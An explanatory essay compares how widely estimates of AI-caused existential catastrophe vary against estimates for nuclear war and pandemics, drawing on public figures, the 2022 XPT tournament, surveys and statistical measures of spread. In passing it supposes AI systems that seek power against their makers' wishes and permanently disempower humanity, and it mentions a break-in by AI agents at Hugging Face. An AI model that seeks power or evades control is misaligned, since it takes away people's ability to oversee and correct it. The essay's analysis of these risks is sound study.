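# Why estimates of AI catastrophe differ so much more than estimates of nuclear or pandemic catastrophe

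## What are these estimates, and how far apart are they?

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. AI researchers, company executives and forecasters have published widely different estimates of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists figures from zero, for the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Estimates of the chance that a nuclear war or a pandemic will devastate humanity are commonly thought to be much closer together.

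Here are nine of the better-known figures for AI, roughly from highest to lowest.

| Person | Year | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2024 | 99.9% | end of human civilization | within 100 years |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | undated | above 95% | "doom", no definition | none |
| Nate Soares | 2021 | 77% | existential catastrophe | by 2070 |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | humanity's future irreversibly damaged | within 10 years of AI that makes human labor obsolete |
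| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2026 | 10% | all humans dead | within a decade |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | 10% | existential catastrophe | by 2120 |
| Yann LeCun | undated | less likely than an asteroid | "doom", no definition | none |
| David Thorstad | 2021 | 0.00002% | existential catastrophe | by 2070 |

People tend to drop the outcome or the deadline when they repeat these estimates. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks for the probability that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) "will destroy all human civilization". Yampolskiy first asks for the time frame, and Fridman suggests a hundred years. Business Insider then reported Yampolskiy's estimate as a 99.9 percent chance of human extinction, which is a narrower outcome than the end of civilization. Fridman's introduction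 gave the figure as "99.99 and many more nines".

The estimates attributed to Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, come largely from other people. Grey and Segerie put him above 95 percent. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a table of published estimates, lists him as "~1", meaning near certainty, with no deadline, and cites a 2022 essay of his about AI "killing literally everyone". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to single p(doom) figures altogether. It also rejects the 99.999 percent that Hinton had attributed to Yudkowsky, calling that "an insane degree of confidence".

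In September 2025, an interviewer on stage asked Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said that he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly," which might mean extinction or something much less severe.

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, has given no percentage. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* records his estimate as "less likely than an asteroid", and Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a newer remark that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century is below one in a million, the first remark puts his estimate below 0.0001 percent. Grey and Segerie list him at less than 0.01 percent, an upper limit a hundred times higher.

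Thorstad, a philosopher skeptical of these risks, gave a figure only when pressed. It amounts to one in five million. The entries for Soares and for Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, are among the clearer ones in the AI Impacts table, because each gives an outcome and a date.

Hinton has given several figures. In 2024 he said he personally thought the existential risk was above 50 percent. In another interview, which Fortune reported, he put the chance of AI taking control away from humans at 10 to 20 percent, and called that a "wild guess". The 10 percent in the table is for the death of everyone, and dates from the week these numbers became front-page news.

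### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the competitive pressure around it, but did not call the work fake.

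Evan Hubinger replied the next day. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill all humans, and he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and many readers took Hubinger's reply for either a blunder or a marketing stunt. Yet people in his position had been quoting similar odds for years. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) says he cannot tell why this post drew such a strong reaction, and wonders whether the cause was the recent break-in by AI agents at the model-sharing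 platform Hugging Face, or Hubinger's cheerful exclamation mark. Axios suggests, more usefully, that people inside a laboratory may say "10 percent" to express enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears it as it would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

That Wednesday, the BBC asked Hinton whether he too believed that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade. He said 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (The News International, *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning*, 2026). A Chinese report of the same interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), adds that Hinton once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in ten or fewer. Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that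 week, warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term, but this time gave no percentage (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

Hubinger's estimate is better specified than most in the table because it has an unambiguous outcome and a deadline of 2036.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Three outcomes come up again and again in this field, and they overlap without matching.

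In the main forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. Today that means more than 800 million deaths. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic would not have reached this threshold. It killed 50 to 100 million people, according to Grey and Segerie, out of a world population of somewhat under two billion.

Forecasting studies need a definition of human extinction that a judge could apply. A large tournament in 2022 defined it as a population below 5,000.

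Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses Ord's definition, under which existential risks threaten "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would a future in which people survive permanently in a far worse condition, for instance under AI systems that never lose power. Such a takeover could be an existential catastrophe without being a global one, if it killed few people. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

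The same person can give quite different estimates for different outcomes. Christiano estimated a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but a 20 percent chance that most humans would die in that period.

Christiano's figures are also conditional estimates: they assume that AI able to replace human labor has arrived. In Growiec and Prettner's usage, p(doom) typically refers to the probability of human extinction this century, and p(doom|TAI) to the probability of extinction once transformative AI has arrived, meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. Someone who puts p(doom|TAI) at 20 percent, and the chance of transformative AI arriving this century at 50 percent, should put p(doom) at about 10 percent, leaving aside dangers from weaker AI. If those two numbers are quoted without saying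 what each one measures, they look like a disagreement between two people.

### Where the numbers come from

An insurer can calculate the frequency of house fires from past records, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Every figure in the table is therefore a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly a person believes that something will happen. If Hinton's probability is 10 percent, he should find extinction within the decade exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different subjective probabilities without either making an arithmetic error.

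Such probabilities must still be consistent with one another. Extinction, for example, can't be more likely than existential catastrophe, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. A forecaster's record can also be checked, since about one in ten of the events to which she gave a 10 percent probability should occur. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built his research on forecasting around that kind of check, which requires a precise question, a deadline and waiting for the outcome. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

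Most of the famous estimates rest only on personal judgment. Scribner quotes Hinton telling CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". These estimates can also change quickly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier.

Surveys collect the same kind of judgment from many people. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 14.4 percent, according to Grey and Segerie. PauseAI gives medians of 5 to 10 percent for that year's survey, depending on the design of the question. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and a minority of very high answers pulls the mean above it. An AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers in December 2024 gave a figure of 10 percent. Globaia's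 *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* notes that this result can't be converted into a risk per year because the survey set no date.

Forecasting tournaments are stricter, because the organizers fix the wording and the deadline, hand out background material, and have participants argue with one another before they settle on an answer. The main example is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated several risks under the same wording. Some were experts on a particular risk, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record on questions that resolve within about two years. AI systems make the forecasts in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a newer project that Harford describes. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. The project also covers much smaller losses, such as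 a thousand deaths, where people can see whether the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

The last method is to split the catastrophe into steps. Suppose it requires that people build a dangerous kind of AI (80 percent), that the AI then seeks power against its makers' wishes (50 percent), and that nobody manages to stop it (25 percent). If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10 percent. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a longer chain to reach his estimate of more than 10 percent by 2070. Critics can see which step they disagree with, but the probability of each step is still subjective.

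### Measuring the distance

For rare disasters, the ratio between two estimates usually matters more than the difference. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent thinks the event ten times as likely as someone who puts it at 0.01 percent, though their estimates are only 0.09 percentage points apart. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude. A logarithmic scale gives every order of magnitude the same length, so the step from 0.01 to 0.1 percent takes up as much room as the step from 1 to 10 percent.

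Suppose 100 people estimate the risk that a dam will fail, and we rank their answers from lowest to highest. The fifth answer is 0.01 percent, which is roughly the 5th percentile, meaning that about 5 percent of the answers are at or below it. Answers near the middle are 0.1 percent, and the ninety-fifth is 10 percent. The 5–95 ratio is the 95th percentile divided by the 5th, here 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. The ratio leaves out the few lowest and highest answers, so one extreme answer cannot create a wide spread by itself.

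On this scale, Yampolskiy's and Hinton's estimates differ by one order of magnitude, while Hinton's and Thorstad's differ by nearly six. Public argument dwells on whether the chance of doom is one in ten or close to certain, but most of the spread is among people who think it will probably not happen.

The scale cannot show Andreessen's estimate of zero, which is infinitely far below all the others. It also compresses differences at the top of the range. Going from 95 to 99.9 percent is a small change as a ratio, but it cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a factor of fifty, from 5 percent to 0.1 percent.

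People usually explain the spread in one of three ways. The first is that forecasters are answering different questions, which use the same word but differ in outcome, deadline and conditions. The second is that forecasters form two camps, one alarmed and one dismissive, with few people in between. The third is that the evidence is too thin to support any probability, so nothing constrains the numbers. Carlsmith's method suggests a fourth possibility, that modest disagreements about each step multiply into a huge disagreement about the final probability.

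The spread matters most to anyone who has to compare AI with other dangers. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose a government wants to act on that statement and gives some other existential catastrophe a 1 percent chance by 2070. AI catastrophe by the same date is 77 times as likely as the other danger on Soares's figure, and 50,000 times less likely on Thorstad's. Averaging the two figures does not help much, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average is 38.5 percent, far above the other danger's 1 percent, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.04 percent, well below it.

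## Is the spread for AI really wider than for nuclear war and pandemics?

In the best data available, estimates vary more widely for AI than for nuclear war. When the same people answered questions with the same wording, their estimates of the probability of extinction covered nearly six orders of magnitude for AI and nearly four for nuclear war. But most of that difference comes from people who consider extinction from AI very unlikely, and it shrinks or disappears under some reasonable changes of method. The comparison with pandemics is much weaker because the organizers of the main study excluded the most relevant questions.

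Well-known p(doom) figures can't show whether estimates vary more for AI than for other risks, because interviewers who ask a researcher for one rarely also ask for a probability of nuclear war. A fair comparison needs the same people to estimate several risks under fixed definitions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI, 14 in biological risks and 13 in nuclear weapons, and about 15 studied existential risk in general. Nearly all participants estimated the chances of human extinction and of a global catastrophe from AI and from nuclear weapons by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

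The organizers spent about six months on the definitions. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that they did this because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" for anything from people finding AI annoying to the end of humanity, which made their numbers very hard to compare.

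First, each participant made estimates alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams and revised their estimates. Next, the organizers merged the teams, so an AI specialist might have to defend a high estimate to a superforecaster with a very low one. Finally, each team read the forecasts of other teams. Participants wrote about five million words of explanation, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports only minimal convergence.

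Paying people for accurate forecasts is hard when the outcome won't be known until 2100. The organizers set aside money for bonuses on questions that resolved by 2024 or 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and scored better the closer they came. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes the forecasts as incentivized for this reason. Karger says more narrowly that the headline numbers are mainly the participants' own beliefs, which nobody was paid for. A participant who wrote one in a trillion for 2100 instead of one in a million therefore lost nothing, which matters when the lowest answers determine how wide the spread looks.

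The sample has obvious weaknesses. About 500 people applied, and Karger calls the selected experts a convenience sample of people who were interested and willing to spend four months on the project. Commenters on the institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, note that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. They also note that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing AI risk.

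These problems make the level of the estimates doubtful, but they matter less when comparing risks, because largely the same people estimated both AI and nuclear war. Still, recruiting through organizations that worry about AI may have raised the upper end of the AI estimates in particular.

### How far apart the individual answers were

The organizers released the individual answers, so anyone can calculate a 5–95 ratio for each risk. The table uses the yearly risk that each answer implies. For instance, a 1 percent chance of extinction between 2023 and 2100 implies a risk of about 0.013 percent in each of those 78 years. The calculation leaves out answers of zero.

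| Cause of extinction | 5th percentile, per year | Median, per year | 95th percentile, per year | 5–95 ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 170 | 489,000 | 5.7 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 5,760 | 3.8 |
| Natural causes, except disease | 1 in 515 million | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 7,800 | 66,500 | 4.8 |

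Over the whole period to 2100, the AI answers run from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th. The nuclear answers run from seven in a million to 4 percent. (Yearly risks compound, so the AI ratio for the whole period is nearer 390,000, but that is still 5.6 orders of magnitude.)

The spread of estimates for AI is therefore about two orders of magnitude wider than for nuclear war. But the spread for natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, is also one order of magnitude wider than for nuclear war. This fits poorly with the common view that AI is the one risk nobody can agree on. Participants in the same tournament disagreed about the risk of extinction from natural causes by a factor of 66,500, even though scientists have a reasonable idea of how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

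The spread is wider for AI than for nuclear war almost entirely because of the answers below the median. In the upper half of the answers, the spreads are similar, with the 95th percentile 46 times the median for AI and 40 times for nuclear war. In the lower half, the median is about 10,700 times the 5th percentile for AI, but only about 140 times for nuclear war. The lower half is so wide for AI because some participants put the chance of AI extinction at one in a thousand and others put it at practically zero.

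Thorstad's estimate of one in five million looks unusually low among the public figures for AI, but it would not have stood out in the tournament, where at least a tenth of the superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2100 an even lower probability.

The figure of 489,000 is not very reliable, because the 5th percentile of the roughly 156 nonzero answers for AI depends on the eight or so lowest. Whether those people write one in a million or one in a billion makes no practical difference to them, but it changes the ratio by a factor of a thousand. Such low answers also depend on how the question is asked. The public's estimates of extinction fell by six orders of magnitude when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages.

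Answers of exactly zero are a bigger problem. Seven of the 163 people who answered the AI question gave zero (4.3 percent), as did 10 of the 161 who answered the nuclear one (6.2 percent). If these answers stayed in, the 5th percentile for nuclear war would be zero and its ratio infinite, while the ratio for AI would be enormous but finite. The ranking of the two spreads would then flip because of a handful of superforecasters, who gave most of the zeros and may only have been rounding down.

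The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is a more reliable measure because a few extremely low answers barely affect it. On a logarithmic scale, the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates spanned several orders of magnitude for every risk, and somewhat more for AI than for nuclear war or natural causes. In a separate survey of the public, the interquartile range was also much larger for AI. But the standard deviation of the public's answers, which measures the typical distance from the average, was nearly the same for every risk, though the zeros had to be left out to calculate it.

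The pattern among experts is less consistent. AI experts disagreed about AI about as much as the superforecasters did, though their estimates were higher, and they disagreed more than the superforecasters about nuclear war. Specialists in general existential risk agreed with one another the most, and their estimates for AI by 2100 varied by only one or two orders of magnitude. Nuclear experts appear to have disagreed slightly more about nuclear war than about AI, contrary to the usual claim that estimates vary more for AI. But there were only 13 or 14 nuclear experts, so two or three people with unusual views could have produced that result.

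Estimates also differ more when the deadline is sooner. AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. For 2100, all but two of the 29 experts who answered gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, a range of about three orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' answers also tended to converge at longer deadlines, most clearly for AI. Part of the reason may be that no probability can exceed 100 percent, so when a longer deadline raises all the estimates, the highest have less room to rise than the lowest. Hubinger and Hinton both gave their 10 percent for the next decade, the kind of short deadline on which people disagree most.

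### Percentage points and ratios

In its summary of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI "in percentage point terms", an important qualification. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. For nuclear extinction, the median nuclear expert gave 0.55 percent and the median superforecaster 0.074 percent, a gap of less than half a point. By this measure, the disagreement about AI is more than five times as large.

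As ratios, the two gaps are practically the same. The AI experts' median is 7.9 times the superforecasters' median for AI, and the nuclear experts' median is 7.4 times the superforecasters' median for nuclear war.

Percentage points are still a reasonable measure, since they track how much is at stake. With eight billion people alive, moving from 0.38 to 3 percent for AI adds about 210 million expected deaths, while moving from 0.074 to 0.55 percent for nuclear war adds about 38 million. A government deciding how much protection to buy should care about that difference. But the larger gap for AI is mostly a by-product of higher estimates. The AI experts and the superforecasters both put AI extinction at about five times the corresponding figure for nuclear extinction, and multiplying two numbers by five also multiplies the difference between them by five. So the gap in percentage points is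 poor evidence that people find AI harder to estimate than nuclear war.

The tie, however, holds for only one outcome and one date. The next table divides the median estimate of experts on each risk by the superforecasters' median, using figures from Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Outcome | Risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI | 200 | 37 | 8 |
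| Extinction | Nuclear weapons | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| Global catastrophe | AI | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| Global catastrophe | Nuclear weapons | 2 | 2 | 2 |

AI has the larger ratio in every column. Its ratio is ten times the nuclear one for extinction by 2030, and almost three times for a global catastrophe by 2100. Over the next few years, the disagreement between these groups is far wider for AI as a ratio, but not in percentage points. The gap for extinction by 2030 is about 0.02 points for both risks, and the gap for a global catastrophe by 2030 is larger for nuclear war, at 0.5 points against 0.34 for AI. For extinction by 2100, the gap is far wider for AI in percentage points, but the ratio is not far larger.

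The nuclear row depends on which figure is used for the experts' median estimate of extinction risk by 2100. An unofficial reanalysis of the raw data gives 3 percent, which would make the nuclear gap about fortyfold, much wider than the gap for AI. The institute's table gives 0.55 percent, from 13 experts, and Karger gives the same figure, rounded, in his interview. The institute's figure is safer to use. The finding that nuclear experts disagree more about nuclear war than about AI also comes from the unofficial reanalysis, which is another reason to give that finding little weight.

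The AI row is also unreliable because the groups are small. Hadshar also reports medians for the top fifth of participants by reciprocal score, which measures how well they predicted what others would say. Only five AI experts are in that top fifth. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters on extinction by 2100 is less than threefold in this group, compared with eightfold in the full sample. For 2050 the gap is fortyfold, slightly more than in the full sample.

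Group medians can also be close when individuals disagree widely. Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical medians for extinction from natural causes, about 0.004 percent by 2100. Karger counts this among his favorite findings because it suggests, rightly, that the experts were not simply gloomier about everything. But individual answers to the same question had a 5–95 ratio of 66,500, so the small gap between the medians is a poor measure of how much people disagreed.

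*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed paper on the results, reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. The participants' forecasting records give no reason to prefer either group's estimates, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

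### The missing pandemic data

The organizers left questions about extinction and global catastrophe from disease out of the main tournament because they and their funders worried about information hazards. A team debating how a pathogen could kill billions of people might write down something useful to a person who wanted to do it. Participants answered these questions only in two surveys, one before the tournament and one after, without written reasons or debate.

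For the main tournament, the organizers chose a milder outcome, a pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity (roughly 80 million people today) within five years. Williams reports the answers in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The next table compares them with the results of the post-tournament survey.

| Outcome | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
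| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% | 8.14% | 3.63% | 2.2 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Natural pathogen kills over 10% | 0.85% | 1% | 0.9 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 |

The superforecasters and experts gave close estimates for natural pandemics, and the superforecasters thought a catastrophe from one was slightly more likely than the experts did. But the experts thought extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did, compared with an eightfold gap for AI by 2100. In percentage points, the gap is still larger for AI, at 2.6 points compared with 1 for engineered pathogens.

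The hundredfold gap is based on very few experts. Williams notes that 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey and only 7 the second, and that they were not a representative sample of the field. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell by about an order of magnitude while the experts' median rose slightly, which implies that the gap was nearer tenfold in June. Even a tenfold gap would be at least as wide as the gap for AI.

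All of these figures are medians, which show how far apart two groups were but not how far apart the individuals were, so there is no pandemic ratio to compare with the 489,000 for AI or the 5,760 for nuclear war. Samotsvety (2024), a small forecasting group, published one of the few lists of individual estimates. Six of its members estimated the chance of a natural pandemic with about a million deaths in the next ten years. Their answers were 10, 21.6, 24, 25, 28 and 30 percent, so the highest was only three times the lowest.

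The six forecasters agree remarkably closely, but agreement was easy on this question. Pandemics of that size have happened several times in living memory, and because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, no estimate could be more than about four and a half times the typical answer of 22 percent. The six are also colleagues who forecast together, so they may think alike.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, does not fill the gap either. In it, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated how large language models (the technology behind AI chatbots) might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Extinction would require about 80,000 times as many deaths.

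People often have the impression that pandemic estimates lie close together, perhaps partly because those estimates usually concern less severe events. For engineered pathogens, the ratio between the two groups' estimates is 2.6 for the death of 1 percent of humanity, 3.8 for 10 percent, and 100 for nearly everyone. For nuclear weapons, it rises from 2 for a global catastrophe by 2100 to 7 for extinction. People who discuss AI usually have extinction or something like it in mind, while a typical pandemic forecast concerns an event like COVID-19. Comparing the two will make AI look exceptionally contentious, even if estimates of extinction from disease vary just as much.

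Published estimates of the worst outcomes show the same pattern. Williams lists figures for disease from Ord's 3.3 percent down to 0.01 percent, a factor of 330, and the institute's list for nuclear war spans a factor of about 316. Hadshar's list for AI runs from Ord's 10 percent down to 0.0005 percent, a factor of 20,000. But the 0.0005 percent figure comes from one author, Fodor. If Fodor is excluded, the lowest estimate is the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, and the factor falls to 26. The entries also differ in outcome and deadline, which may explain some of the distance between them. Ord's, for example, are for existential catastrophe by 2120, while the tournament's are for extinction by 2100.

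## How much of the spread comes from people answering different questions?

Differences between the questions can probably explain a factor of a few hundred between two p(doom) figures. The published figures differ by a factor of about five million, so most of the spread must come from something else. Two estimates can differ in the outcome, the deadline, the conditions and the causes they count. The format of the question also matters, and in one experiment on the public it changed the typical answer much more than any of these differences.

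### Outcomes and causes

Two people at Anthropic have given similar numbers for different outcomes. Amodei has predicted a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. Hubinger gave a chance of more than 10 percent that every human dies. Amodei's outcome could leave most people alive, so his estimate of extinction may be well below Hubinger's.

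Some estimates measure lost value instead of the chance of an event. In 2019 Christiano said that the risk of failing to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, according to Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, so a 10 percent loss could mean a 10 percent chance of losing everything or a 50 percent chance of losing a fifth of the value.

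Four years later, Christiano gave his 46 percent chance of irreversible damage to humanity's future. The two figures are compatible if the damage would on average remove about 22 percent of the future's value, since 0.46 × 0.22 is about 0.10. He may also have become more pessimistic, or the gap may be noise. He warned his interviewer in 2019, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

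People also count different causes. Aird lists two 2020 estimates from AI safety researchers, about 5 percent from Rohin Shah and 50 percent from Buck Shlegeris. Shah's figure covered only catastrophes in which AI systems work against humans, while Shlegeris's covered existential catastrophe from AI in general. The broader category could include a dictator who uses AI to take power permanently, or a nuclear war that starts because an AI system misreads a radar signal. Some of the tenfold gap may come from such cases, but measuring how much would require asking both men both questions.

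Ord's 10 percent estimate is for "unaligned" AI. *The Precipice* also discusses deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to a future that AI controls, but gives no separate estimate for either, so it is unclear whether the 10 percent includes them. James Fodor, a critic of the book, replied with an estimate of 0.05 percent for only one pathway to catastrophe.

Fodor's figure also shows how a clerical error can create disagreement. Hadshar's list of published estimates gives it as 0.0005 percent, a hundredth of the 0.05 percent in Aird's database. Since 0.05 percent is 0.0005 as a decimal, somebody probably added a percent sign without converting the number. Using 0.05 percent instead reduces the spread of estimates in Hadshar's list from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 200, which is smaller than the factor of 316 for nuclear war.

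A careful definition doesn't entirely settle which disasters count as AI disasters. In mid-2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, asked about global catastrophes that AI directly causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some participants thought AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated non-AI dangers as substantial risks of their own. A person from each group could expect the same wars and epidemics and still give different probabilities for an AI catastrophe.

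### Deadlines

Suppose someone believes that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction in any given decade, and that this risk stays constant. Humanity then has a 90 percent chance of surviving each decade. There are 74 years, or 7.4 decades, between 2026 and 2100, so the chance of surviving all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself 7.4 times:

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 1 − 0.46 = 0.54

Someone who thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is a constant 10 percent per decade could also truthfully give it as 1 percent per year, 37 percent by 2070, 54 percent by 2100 or 65 percent within a century. Someone else might say 10 percent by 2100. Both could be described as having "a p(doom) of 10 percent", though the second person's estimate implies a risk of only 1.4 percent per decade.

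People quote real estimates just as loosely. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, sees at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction. The newspaper's summary doesn't say by when. Hubinger's figure is above 10 percent for the next decade. If Nanda meant this century and the risk is constant, a 10 percent risk works out to less than 2 percent per decade, under a fifth of Hubinger's figure.

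A deadline can also change when someone repeats an estimate. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept Hubinger's ten-year deadline in its headline. But Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his post correctly and then describes it as a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. If the annual risk were constant, a 10 percent risk by the end of 2030 would be about 22 percent over the full decade.

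The constant rate is assumed for convenience, and many people who worry about AI would reject it. If the danger is concentrated in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence, someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 should give nearly the same probability of catastrophe by 2036 as by 2100. Someone who expects it in the 2060s should give almost no probability by 2036 and perhaps a high one by 2100. Converting a figure for one date into a figure for another therefore requires knowing when the forecaster expects the danger to come.

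### Conditions

In a 2014 interview, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong first gave humanity a two-thirds chance of surviving AI. He then lowered this to 50 percent for an AI that is "actually superintelligent" and 60 percent for AI in general. Aird therefore records Armstrong's estimate of the risk as "50, 40, or 33%".

Forecasters also differ in whether they assume that people will try to prevent the disaster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares in March 2026. Kestin and Soares asked attendees a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but told them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was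 in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among the researchers.

The added assumption may account for some of this tenfold gap, because it removes one of the main reasons for optimism, which is that governments will step in when the danger becomes obvious. But Kestin and Soares point out other differences. The audience had chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023. The attendees also chose from seven ranges, while the researchers had typed in a number. The lowest range was "under 5%", so someone who thought the chance was one in a million gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%. This format can't capture most of the spread that the XPT found.

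Asking the same people to forecast under two different assumptions gives a cleaner measure of how much the question matters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert thought a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It is the largest test of how much the wording matters to people who know the technology. The survey randomly gave each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A separate question asked all participants to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people,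 and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The table combines figures from the paper and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
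| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
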